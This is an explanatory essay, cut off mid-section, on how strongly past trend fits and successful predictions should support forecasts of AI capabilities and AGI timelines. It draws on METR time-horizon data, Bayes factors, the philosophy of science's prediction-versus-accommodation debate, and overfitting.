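# How much past fits should confirm forecasts of AI capabilities and timelines

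## What does it mean for an AI forecast to fit the past?

AI forecasting estimates what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across cognitive work, and an estimate of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline. Timelines are hard to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. Forecasters instead support their timelines by showing that a curve fits data from earlier AI systems, or that their own earlier predictions came true.

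Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read argument of this sort in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). It starts from training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. Algorithms also improved over those years, so the same amount of calculation produced a better model. Aschenbrenner multiplied the two gains together and estimated that this combined measure, called effective compute, rose 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between GPT-2 and GPT-4. At the long-run rates, about half an order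 of magnitude a year from compute and half from algorithms, it would rise another four orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, though Aschenbrenner's best guess was about five.

To get from there to AGI, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argues that one more jump of that size, together with better tools and training for working as an agent, could plausibly produce AGI, by which he means a system able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He defends the forecast by its fit to the past, calling the trendlines "astonishingly consistent" and counting more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute over which scaling has held. He also warns that the error bars are large, that training data may run short and that the comparison with schoolchildren is imperfect.

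Effective compute has grown consistently, and so has the measured performance that rises with it. But the last step, from "smart high-schooler" to AI researcher, rests on three comparisons that Aschenbrenner drew after seeing the models, so a reader could accept every point on the graph and still doubt the date.

### Kinds of forecast

Aschenbrenner's argument draws on several methods that other forecasters use separately.

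A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data or training compute. It is usually a power law, in which each doubling of the input cuts the error by the same fraction.

Benchmark extrapolations project future test scores from past ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to more than 86% for several models by 2024. By then, the test was barely useful for distinguishing between the leading models.

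Time-horizon trends avoid that ceiling, at least for a while, by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

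In a compute-based timeline, advanced AI arrives when available effective compute reaches an estimated requirement. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy is the most influential example. Cotra based the requirement on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

Expert forecasts rest on people's judgement, which researchers collect through surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Differing definitions of AGI cause the most visible problems here, because two forecasts of "AGI" may not be about the same thing. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which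 is a broader target than Aschenbrenner's system that can do an AI researcher's work.

### What the forecaster knew and what the forecaster used

The terms for sorting these successes come from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that early writers said a theory predicted a fact if nobody had yet verified the fact when the theorist built the theory. That made the strength of evidence depend on timing, and some later philosophers asked instead whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. For example, astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but Einstein did not build the theory to fit it.

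Agreement between a theory and data is accommodation if somebody used the data to build or adjust the theory, and prediction if nobody did, whether or not the data were already known. Data are temporally novel if they were unknown when the theorist built the theory, and use-novel if the theorist did not use them to build it.

The time-horizon work has examples of all four. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and the slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The line's close fit to the models of 2019 to early 2025 is accommodation, because the researchers chose its slope and height to match them. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was not in the data used for the fit. METR estimated its horizon at nearly five hours, above the line. The prediction that exponential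 growth would continue was successful, but the predicted pace was somewhat off.

A forecast Cotra made on January 14, 2026 illustrates temporal novelty. It estimated the best measured time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. No 2026 measurements existed yet, so any that followed would be temporally novel. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The new data counted against the forecast but were still novel, because novelty describes how data relate to a theory and not whether they support it.

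Old data can be use-novel if the forecast was not fitted to it. Kwa and colleagues fitted a second trend to the 2023–2025 models alone, leaving out the very short tasks they had written to measure earlier systems, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. The older models were public knowledge, but this second fit did not use them. The agreement is weaker than it sounds because the recent trend was about 20% faster and the longer trend also includes the recent models. A researcher who knows the old results may also unintentionally shape a method around them, and no statistical procedure removes this problem.

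Philosophers disagree about whether predicting new data is in itself better evidence for a theory than fitting data already known, which they call accommodation. Statisticians worry, more practically, that a flexible enough curve will fit the noise in past data along with the pattern. Both issues require a measure of how much a successful prediction or fit supports a hypothesis.

### The Bayes factor

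The measure is a ratio. Take two rival views and ask how probable each made the thing that happened:

Bayes factor = P(outcome, if view A is true) ÷ P(outcome, if view B is true)

Your odds for A over B after seeing an outcome should be your earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave that outcome. If A made the outcome 80% likely and B made it 70% likely, the ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, which is almost no evidence. Someone who began with even odds would move to 53% for A. If B made the outcome only 10% likely, the ratio is 8, and the same person would move to 89%.

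Aschenbrenner's line can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. Suppose effective compute rises by another five orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, as the line predicts. Someone who believed in AGI by 2027 might have given that rise an 80% chance, while a sceptic who thought data or money would run out might have given it 10%. The rise would then favour the believer over this sceptic by 8 to 1. Another sceptic might have expected spending to continue but result in good chatbots that cannot hold down a job, a possibility Aschenbrenner also raises. If that sceptic gave the rise a 70% chance, it would favour the believer by only 8 to 7, even though the line was exactly right.

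Repeated successes strengthen the evidence slowly. Five independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 to 1, combine to just under 2 to 1, and sixteen are needed to pass 8 to 1. Successive points on a single trend are also rarely independent, because the same investment and research habits affect all of them.

Forecasters can also claim only the probabilities that their forecasts implied before the result was known. Someone who said only that AI would keep improving did not put 80% on any particular figure, and neither did someone who changed their forecast after seeing the result.

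### Five things a success might support

Even a large Bayes factor supports only a particular claim, and a forecast of AGI usually depends on several. A successful forecast might support a claim about the value of a parameter, the shape of a curve, whether the curve will continue, how the measured quantity relates to AGI, or how reliable the forecaster is. METR's time-horizon line shows how a success can support one of these claims much more than another.

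The doubling time is the best-supported parameter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, that shift moves the date at which the trend line crosses any given horizon by about eight months. So support for the line's slope does not establish even the line's height.

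How strongly past data support one curve shape depends heavily on which other shape it is compared with. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-shaped logistic curve is harder to exclude. A logistic curve with ceiling K has the form K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀))), which is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(r(t−t₀)) well before the midpoint t₀. Early data are therefore about equally probable under both curves, and the Bayes factor is near 1. METR notes that small changes in such data can give wildly different ceilings. The shape also depends on how task difficulty is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes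 to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's axis.

Whether the curve continues depends on causes that may change. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to estimate when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval excludes future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which they said account for most of their uncertainty. Forecasting a slowdown is no safer by default. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted too early that falling birth rates were about to level off.

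A dispute from November 2026 concerns the same step. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered separately whether it would compound. The findings persuaded Davidson strongly that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed is strong evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments blocks any large gain, but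 weak evidence against the view that the shortage slows progress only later, because on that view too the first doubling would have gone smoothly.

It is also unclear how a measured trend relates to AGI. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* says that extending a steady line by a year or two often works, but that nobody knows what height of the line corresponds to the outcomes people care about. METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found continued exponential gains on some capabilities. The article also reports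 that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, an outcome that even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would have left open.

The same result can raise confidence in a trend and lower confidence in the forecaster. Cotra had started from the long-run doubling time, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised the median to 24 because growth might have sped up. The Opus 4.6 estimate was noisy (its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but it supported the expectation that horizons would keep climbing while counting against Cotra's record of judging how fast. Even an accurate forecast would not have settled much about AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on MMLU by a given year, may be poorly calibrated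 on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence.

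## Does a successful prediction confirm a theory more than a fit to known facts?

Suppose two forecasters publish the same curve for AI progress. One drew it in 2022 and later results have fallen on it, while the other drew it last week to fit those results. Many people would trust the older curve more, even though both fit the same points. This reaction is a form of predictivism, the view that data confirm a theory more when the theory predicted them than when it was built to accommodate them. To confirm a theory here means to give some reason to believe it, not necessarily to prove it. Philosophers have argued over predictivism since the 1840s, mostly with examples from physics and astronomy.

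### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

William Whewell, a Cambridge historian and philosopher of science, thought that discoveries start as guesses. He wrote that most people can reach right guesses only by trying wrong ones, and that a good scientist brings each guess into "rigid contact with facts". But a theorist can keep adjusting a guess until it matches the facts that prompted it, so Whewell put special weight on agreement with facts the theorist had not considered. In an 1840 passage reproduced in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*, he argued that a false theory adjusted to fit one class of phenomena could never exactly match a different class that nobody had in mind. He called such agreement between separate lines of evidence the consilience of inductions, and gave Newton's theory of gravitation as an example. Consilience requires facts that are different in kind as well as unforeseen, so one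 more point on the same curve would not qualify.

John Stuart Mill denied that a successful prediction confirms a theory more than a fit to known facts. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers should care about them. Mill accepted that true consequences could prove a hypothesis, but only if no other law would have led to the same consequences. That condition depends on the rival theories, much as the denominator of a Bayes factor does, and not on when the prediction was made.

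In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that prediction seems to matter because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some reason for it, such as a known mechanism. If the data then agree, both the reason and the data support the hypothesis, whereas a hypothesis drawn from the data has only the data to support it. If the early proposal was just a guess, making it before seeing the data adds no support. On this account, the 2022 forecaster deserves extra credit only for having had a good reason in 2022, and a reader who knows that reason can weigh it directly.

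### Popper, Lakatos and the orbit of Mercury

Karl Popper revived the subject in the twentieth century while trying to separate science from pseudoscience. He thought that the followers of Marx's theory of history and of Freudian psychoanalysis could adjust those theories to explain any event. General relativity, by contrast, implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by a specific amount, and the astronomers who measured it during the 1919 eclipse might have found a different one. Popper counted only risky predictions like this in a theory's favor. However, he thought that passing such a test showed only that the theory had survived it, and he denied that any evidence could make a theory probable, so he was not quite a predictivist in the modern sense.

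Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when results go against the programme. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact and at least some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating, which means its supporters keep revising the belt without correctly predicting anything new. According to *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation* (Collins, 1994), Lakatos even claimed that a programme can replace its rival only by making correct novel predictions.

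Whether a fact could confirm a theory then depended on what made it novel. Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if earlier knowledge had made it improbable or ruled it out. *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022) recounts that this seemed to mean already known facts could not confirm a new theory, and that Mercury was an obvious counterexample, because scientists treat the long-known anomaly in its orbit as very strong evidence for general relativity. Syrjänen also asks us to imagine a theorist who develops a theory without knowing that a colleague is about to publish a result that fits it. The result already exists, so it is not temporally novel, but the theorist could not have used it. It is hard to see why the date of the colleague's discovery should weaken the evidence.

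Cases like these moved many philosophers from temporal novelty to use-novelty. Use-novelty is harder to check than a publication date because it depends on what the theorist had in mind, which is often private. Some critics also find it odd that a theorist's thoughts should matter at all. Syrjänen asks whether we should believe general relativity less if Einstein had known about the bending of starlight in advance and used it to construct the theory, since the equations would be the same.

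### Can data support a theory that somebody built to fit them?

The most extreme form of predictivism holds that data used to construct a theory give it no support. Ronald Giere argued for this in 1984, writing that known facts a scientist builds into a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it is no evidence that it is true.

Colin Howson answered Giere's argument with a counterexample. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, doing this 1,000 times and drawing black 600 times. The person then proposes that about 60% of the tickets are black, give or take three percentage points. Giere's argument implies that the sample cannot support this hypothesis, because the hypothesis came from the sample. But by ordinary statistical standards the sample supports it very well, since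 600 black draws would be almost impossible if only 40% of the tickets were black.

Howson argued that Giere had confused the experiment with its result. The person would have proposed a percentage that matched the sample, whatever it was, so a fit was certain. But the sample was not certain to contain 600 black tickets, and that result is improbable unless the true share is near 60%.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out another absurd consequence of Giere's view. Suppose a theory has predicted many results, and its author modifies it to fit one more while still fitting all the others. On Giere's view, the new version has no support because its author built it to fit all these results, while the old version remains well supported even though it fits fewer of them.

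The urn is a favourable case, however, because everyone agrees beforehand that the share of black tickets stays fixed, that each draw is independent of the last, and that only one number is unknown. The figure of 600 does nothing to establish those assumptions. If someone had secretly swapped the tickets halfway through, the same calculation would still have produced 60%. A growth rate estimated from past AI systems is like the percentage of black tickets, but the assumption that growth will continue in the same way is much less secure than the assumptions about the urn.

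Known facts also cause a technical difficulty for Bayesian reasoning, called the problem of old evidence. On the standard Bayesian account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if learning e raises the probability of h, so that P(h | e) is greater than P(h). But anyone who already knows e gives it a probability of 1, which makes P(h | e) equal to P(h). Taken literally, this means Mercury's orbit could not support general relativity. Howson's solution was to use the probabilities a person would have if they did not know e. A Bayes factor for a past result needs the same adjustment.

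### Predicting 99 coin flips

Patrick Maher made the best-known argument that a successful prediction confirms a theory more than a fit to known facts. His *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) describes two versions of an experiment with an apparently normal coin. In the first, a person watches 99 flips that look random, reads the results back and adds that flip 100 will be heads. In the second, a person writes down all 100 results in advance, with heads for flip 100, and the first 99 flips match the list exactly. Both people have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 flips agree with it. Yet the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on flip 100 at around one half in the first version and near one in the second.

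Bayes's rule gives the same answer. Suppose that before the experiment we think there is a one in a million chance that the predictor has some perfectly reliable method, and that otherwise the predictor is guessing. A reliable method would get all 99 flips right. The chance that a guesser would do so is

(1/2)⁹⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰

After 99 successes, the odds that the predictor's method is reliable are therefore about 10⁻⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻³⁰), or roughly 6 × 10²³ to 1, which should convince even someone who began very sceptical. The watcher could repeat the 99 known results with or without a reliable method, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the probability of a reliable method stays at one in a million. With these assumptions, a predictor would need only 20 correct flips to bring the odds to about even, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

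On Maher's account, the successful predictions count because they are evidence about the method that produced the list. They would not count if we already knew that the predictor was guessing or that the method was perfect, because we would then learn nothing more about the method from the 99 successes. In one of Maher's stranger exceptions, an experimenter flips the coin beforehand, then runs the watching version if flip 100 was heads and the predicting version if it was tails. Anyone who knew this would have reason to doubt a predictor who said that flip 100 would be heads.

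A successful prediction can also be weaker evidence when many people were guessing. *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus's survey of the debate, describes Eric Barnes's version of the coin-flip example, in which a whole community makes predictions and one person's success starts to look like a lottery win. No realistic crowd would include someone who guessed 99 flips correctly by luck, but if a million people each guessed 20 flips, about one would get them all right. Syrjänen similarly objects that when many researchers compete for a long time, some theories will make impressive predictions without being true.

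Maher thinks the history of chemistry fits the argument. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in the periodic table to describe three undiscovered elements. Chemists were sceptical until they found gallium and scandium, which matched two of the descriptions. They then came to expect the third as well, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before the third element, germanium, was discovered. The table already covered 62 elements, so two more matching cases should hardly have changed chemists' minds if they were only counting cases. Maher concludes that the successes convinced them that Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns worked. Other scholars dispute this, and Douglas and Magnus think it remains unclear how far chemists were persuaded by the new elements and how far by the table's orderly account of the known ones. The two effects are difficult to separate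 because they happened at the same time.

Marc Lange offered a different explanation of the coin case by changing one detail. Suppose the 99 flips alternate between heads and tails, and both the watcher and the predictor say that the alternation will continue. We would then trust the watcher almost as much as the predictor, even though the watcher accommodated the data rather than predicting them.

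Lange concluded that the important question is whether the parts of a theory are connected. "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number" is an arbitrary conjunction, because evidence for one half does not support the other. The watcher's list of random-looking flips appears to be an arbitrary conjunction of 100 separate claims. When someone predicts 99 of them correctly, we begin to suspect that something we have not noticed connects them. The alternating sequence has an obvious pattern, so we can suspect a connection without the predictor's success. A steady trend in AI progress looks more like the alternating sequence than like Maher's random one. Anyone who plots the points can see the trend, so a forecaster who extrapolated it early deserves less extra credit than Maher's predictor.

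### The wavelength of sodium light

John Worrall's account focuses much more on the structure of the theory than on the person who built it. Many theories have a core that leaves some quantities open, called free parameters, which scientists have to set from data. His standard example is the wave theory of light. Its core is that light is a wave, which does not fix the wavelength of any particular light, such as the yellow light of a sodium lamp.

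To find that wavelength, a physicist can shine the light through two narrow slits and measure the bright and dark bands on a screen. For small angles, the textbook formula is

wavelength = (distance between slits × distance between bright bands) ÷ distance to screen

If the slits are half a millimetre apart, the screen is one metre away and the bright bands are 1.18 millimetres apart, the wavelength is about 590 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The physicist then has a more specific theory, that light is a wave and sodium light has a wavelength of 590 nanometres. This theory fits the measured spacing perfectly, but a different spacing would have led the physicist to a different wavelength. Worrall therefore says that the spacing gives conditional confirmation. If light is a wave, the spacing is excellent evidence that the wavelength is 590 nanometres, but it is no evidence that light is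 a wave.

Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory has much less freedom to fit new results. It predicts that the same light, passing through a single slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, will produce its first dark band about 5.9 millimetres from the centre of the screen. Nobody used that distance to set the wavelength, and the measurement could contradict the prediction. If they agree, the result supports both the specific theory and the core, which Worrall calls unconditional confirmation.

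A theory's core can also imply facts without any parameter to adjust. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards, for example. Nicolaus Copernicus's theory implies this because the earth overtakes other planets, or they overtake it, as they all circle the sun. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to match. Both systems could describe the motion, but on Worrall's view it supports only the Copernican core, and it does so even though people had observed it for thousands of years before Copernicus.

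Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* also discusses the discovery of Neptune, which shows how an adjustment can gain support later. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. In 1845 and 1846, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it, and they chose the planet's position to account for the discrepancy. At that stage, the motion of Uranus supported their proposal only for someone who already accepted Newton's theory. The proposal gained further support when astronomers found the planet.

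Worrall also tested predictivism against a famous success of the wave theory of light. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel's version of the theory implied that a small round object should have a bright spot in the middle of its shadow. Nobody expected this, and an experiment confirmed it. Worrall reads the record as showing that scientists at the time paid more attention to how well Fresnel explained the bands at the edges of shadows, which they had known about for years. He finds it reasonable that they gave the surprising result no special weight, because both results followed from the theory once the light's wavelength was set.

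The same distinction applies to METR's time-horizon trend. Kwa and colleagues used the data to set the doubling time at 207 days. For someone who already accepts steady exponential growth, the data strongly support 207 days over 400. But exponential growth is compatible with almost any doubling time, so the value itself gives no reason to accept exponential growth in the first place. How closely the points follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale does bear on whether growth is exponential.

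Worrall's account works best when a theory has clear equations with parameters that anyone can count. Douglas and Magnus object that many theories lack such equations, particularly early on, and that it is too strict to give a core theory no credit for the facts its supporters used. The first objection matters for AI timelines because a forecast's free parameters are often judgements that nobody has written down.

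### Fudging, good aim and endorsement

Peter Lipton thought accommodation is suspect because it invites fudging. A scientist who knows the answer in advance, Lipton wrote, "does whatever it takes to get it". In the eighteenth century, for example, chemists who believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston learned that some materials gain weight when they burn. One proposal was that phlogiston has negative weight. This fits the observation but fits badly with everything else chemists knew about matter. A scientist who does not yet know the result cannot fudge the theory to match it.

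Fudging is a defect in the theory itself, so in principle a critic could look for it directly and ignore whether the data came before or after the theory. Lipton replied that scientists are poor judges of their own work. Someone who has spent months making a theory fit may sincerely find the result natural. Others therefore have reason to look more carefully when they know that a theory was made to fit the data.

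Roger White compared the theorist to an archer who may or may not have good aim. When a theory fits a fact, one possible explanation is that the theorist designed it to fit. If we can rule that out, the fit is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories was reliably aimed at the truth. If the theorist did design the theory to fit, that already explains the fit, so the fit is not evidence about the theorist's aim.

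White believed that this advantage would remain even for an observer who knew all the evidence scientists had at the time. The reliability of a theorist's choices depends on instruments, the senses and principles of reasoning, and nobody fully knows how reliable those are, so a successful prediction still adds some information about them. White therefore regarded the account as a defence of strong predictivism, the view that prediction matters in itself and not merely as a sign of some other merit.

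Barnes thought that both sides were wrong to concentrate on how a theory came about instead of on who endorsed it and on what basis. Barnes counts a fact as novel for a person if that person, who need not have built the theory, publicly gave it a high enough probability without relying on observations of the fact. If the fact then turns out as the theory implies, the success supports the background beliefs that led the person to endorse the theory, and through them the theory itself. Prediction also becomes a matter of degree on this account, since a person who gives a theory a probability of 95% has predicted its consequences more strongly than one who gives it 60%.

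This definition suits forecasting better than the older ones because many people who argue from a trend did not draw it. A researcher who publicly backed someone else's curve, with a stated probability and reasons, can earn credit when new data fit it. The person who drew the curve earns little if they gave it only a small chance of continuing.

Howson did not think any of this was necessary. In an illustrative case, two rival hypotheses each have a prior probability of 30%. The rigid one implies the observed result. The flexible one has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives that result. After seeing the result, a supporter of the flexible hypothesis sets the parameter to that value. The adjusted hypothesis now implies the result too, but its prior probability was only 3%, because it is one of ten versions sharing the original 30%. Since both hypotheses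 imply the result, observing it doesn't change the 10 to 1 ratio in favor of the rigid one.

The rigid hypothesis was ahead from the start, which makes it look as if prediction has beaten accommodation. The ratio would be the same if people had written down both hypotheses after the experiment. The flexible hypothesis as a whole does lose probability relative to the rigid one, by a Bayes factor of 10, because the result had a probability of 10% under it and 100% under the rigid one. Its flexibility causes that loss, and the dates of the hypotheses don't affect it.

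### An advantage for accommodation

Dellsén considers whether the data are accurate, which nearly all of these arguments assume, and finds one respect in which accommodation is better. A scientist who has already committed to a prediction has a motive to make the results agree with it, while someone who collects data before forming a hypothesis cannot bias them towards it. All else being equal, the accommodated data are more likely to be accurate.

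The bending can be deliberate. Around 2000, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön reported semiconductor results that agreed with accepted theory, but he had never run the experiments. In surveys that Dellsén cites, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating or altering data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. The bending can also be unconscious. In 1903, René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he said he detected as a slight brightening of electric sparks. N-rays do not exist, but more than 40 other French scientists also reported seeing the effect.

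Even a correct theory can attract this suspicion. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance implied that yellow peas would outnumber green ones by 3 to 1 in the second generation, and Mendel reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher analysed the experiments in 1936 and concluded that someone, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of the data to match what Mendel expected. Fisher's conclusion is still disputed.

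To show how doubt about data carries over to a theory, Dellsén uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for updating on uncertain evidence. If H is the hypothesis and D is the claim that the reported data are accurate,

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

Suppose H would have a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 20% if they are not. Someone who is 98% sure of accommodated data ends up at about 79% for H. Someone who is only 90% sure of predicted data ends up at 74%. (These figures are invented, and a smaller gap in trust would make a smaller difference.)

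Dellsén argues that in most real cases prediction has one kind of advantage and accommodation another, with no general way to tell which is larger. Accommodation's advantage depends on the people who report the data having a stake in the hypothesis. It shrinks if other researchers can easily check the results, and it disappears if readers collected the data themselves. There is therefore less cause for concern when an independent group's measurements match a forecaster's prediction than when a company predicts its own model's score and then reports it.

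### Weak predictivism

Scientists are divided. Schindler asked 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science whether a theory is better supported by new phenomena that it correctly predicts or by known phenomena that it explains. Among both the natural scientists and the philosophers, 54.7% chose new phenomena, compared with 36.4% of the social scientists. Around a third of the natural scientists and philosophers, and 42.5% of the social scientists, thought that the two count the same. The question did not cover people's reasons, so we can't tell how many of those who chose new phenomena value prediction for itself and how many worry that theories are fudged to fit known phenomena.

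Most philosophers in the debate now accept some version of weak predictivism, on which prediction is a sign of something else that matters. Maher thinks it indicates a reliable method, Lange that the theory's parts belong together, and Worrall that the theory did not need the predicted fact as an input. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober think it indicates that nobody has overfitted the data, and Deborah Mayo that the theory has passed a severe test. White, who defended the strong form, wrote that the weak one "is not controversial". Critics also concede much of it. Collins rejects the idea that prediction has value of its own, but agrees that learning that a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory's structure. Syrjänen thinks the advantages are modest and limited to special circumstances.

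If a successful prediction is only a sign that a theory has some other good quality, a reader who can check for that quality directly doesn't need the prediction. A reader who had a theory's equations, its data, every version tried and the reason for each choice could count the free parameters, see which data were used to set them and look for fudging. Learning that the theory was finished before the last data arrived would then add little. The same reasoning applies to the two identical AI curves. If a reader can see the curves and all the reasons for them, both deserve the same confidence, regardless of which forecaster came first. White would still give the early forecaster some credit for good aim.

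Douglas and Magnus reply that working scientists never have such complete information. They describe a scientist who secretly collects some evidence, adjusts a theory to fit it and then announces as a prediction that the evidence will appear. When the experiment succeeds again, the evidence is real and the theory fits it, but the scientist has misled everyone about how strongly the success supports the theory, because they will take it as a sign that the theory needed no adjusting. Douglas and Magnus also point out that part of a scientist's expertise is tacit, so even an honest and thorough account would leave something out.

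A successful prediction therefore adds more when readers can inspect less of the reasoning behind it. METR's trend line has few parameters, and other people have rerun the analysis, so a reader can judge most of it without knowing when the line was drawn. A forecaster who predicts a date for AGI from personal judgement gives outsiders much less to inspect, so a record of earlier predictions may be one of the few checks they have.

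## When does fitting a model to data weaken the support those data give it?

Measurements contain noise as well as whatever pattern a researcher is looking for. A benchmark score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test, and the date of an AI release depends partly on the company's schedule. A curve that follows such data too closely fits the noise along with the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting, and then predicts new data less accurately.

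Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at roughly 12:00 fits these times well enough. The hypothesis that it repeats those exact times in a three-day cycle fits them perfectly, but few people would rely on it to plan a journey.

The same thing happens with trends. Suppose, as an invented example, that a quantity grows by exactly one unit a year and each year's measurement is wrong by up to 0.3. A forecaster with five measurements could draw the best straight line through them. But a fourth-degree curve can hit all five, because a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points, as Fitelson and Sharber point out in *Some Remarks on the Model Selection Problem*.

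| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Measurement | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | none yet |
| Straight line | 1.04 | 2.03 | 3.02 | 4.01 | 5.00 | 5.99 |
| Fourth-degree curve | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 13.2 |

The fourth-degree curve fits better than the line in every year the forecaster used, but it misses year 6 by more than seven units and is above 38 by year 7. Extending the curve by one year multiplies the measurement errors by as much as ten and adds the results. The line has only two adjustable parameters, its slope and height, and in this example the errors mostly cancel.

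Large neural networks can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. The abstract *What is overfitting?* distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. A model overfits in the first sense if it does much worse on new data than on its training data, and in the second if a simpler model would have done better on new data. Benign overfitting seems paradoxical only to someone who expects simpler models to do better. It shows that counting parameters is an imperfect way to measure the risk of overfitting, but it gives a forecaster little reason to trust a polynomial drawn through five points.

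### Akaike's score

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to discount a good fit. Fit the model as well as possible, take the natural logarithm of the probability that this best version gives to the data (its log-likelihood), and subtract the number of free parameters:

score = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of free parameters

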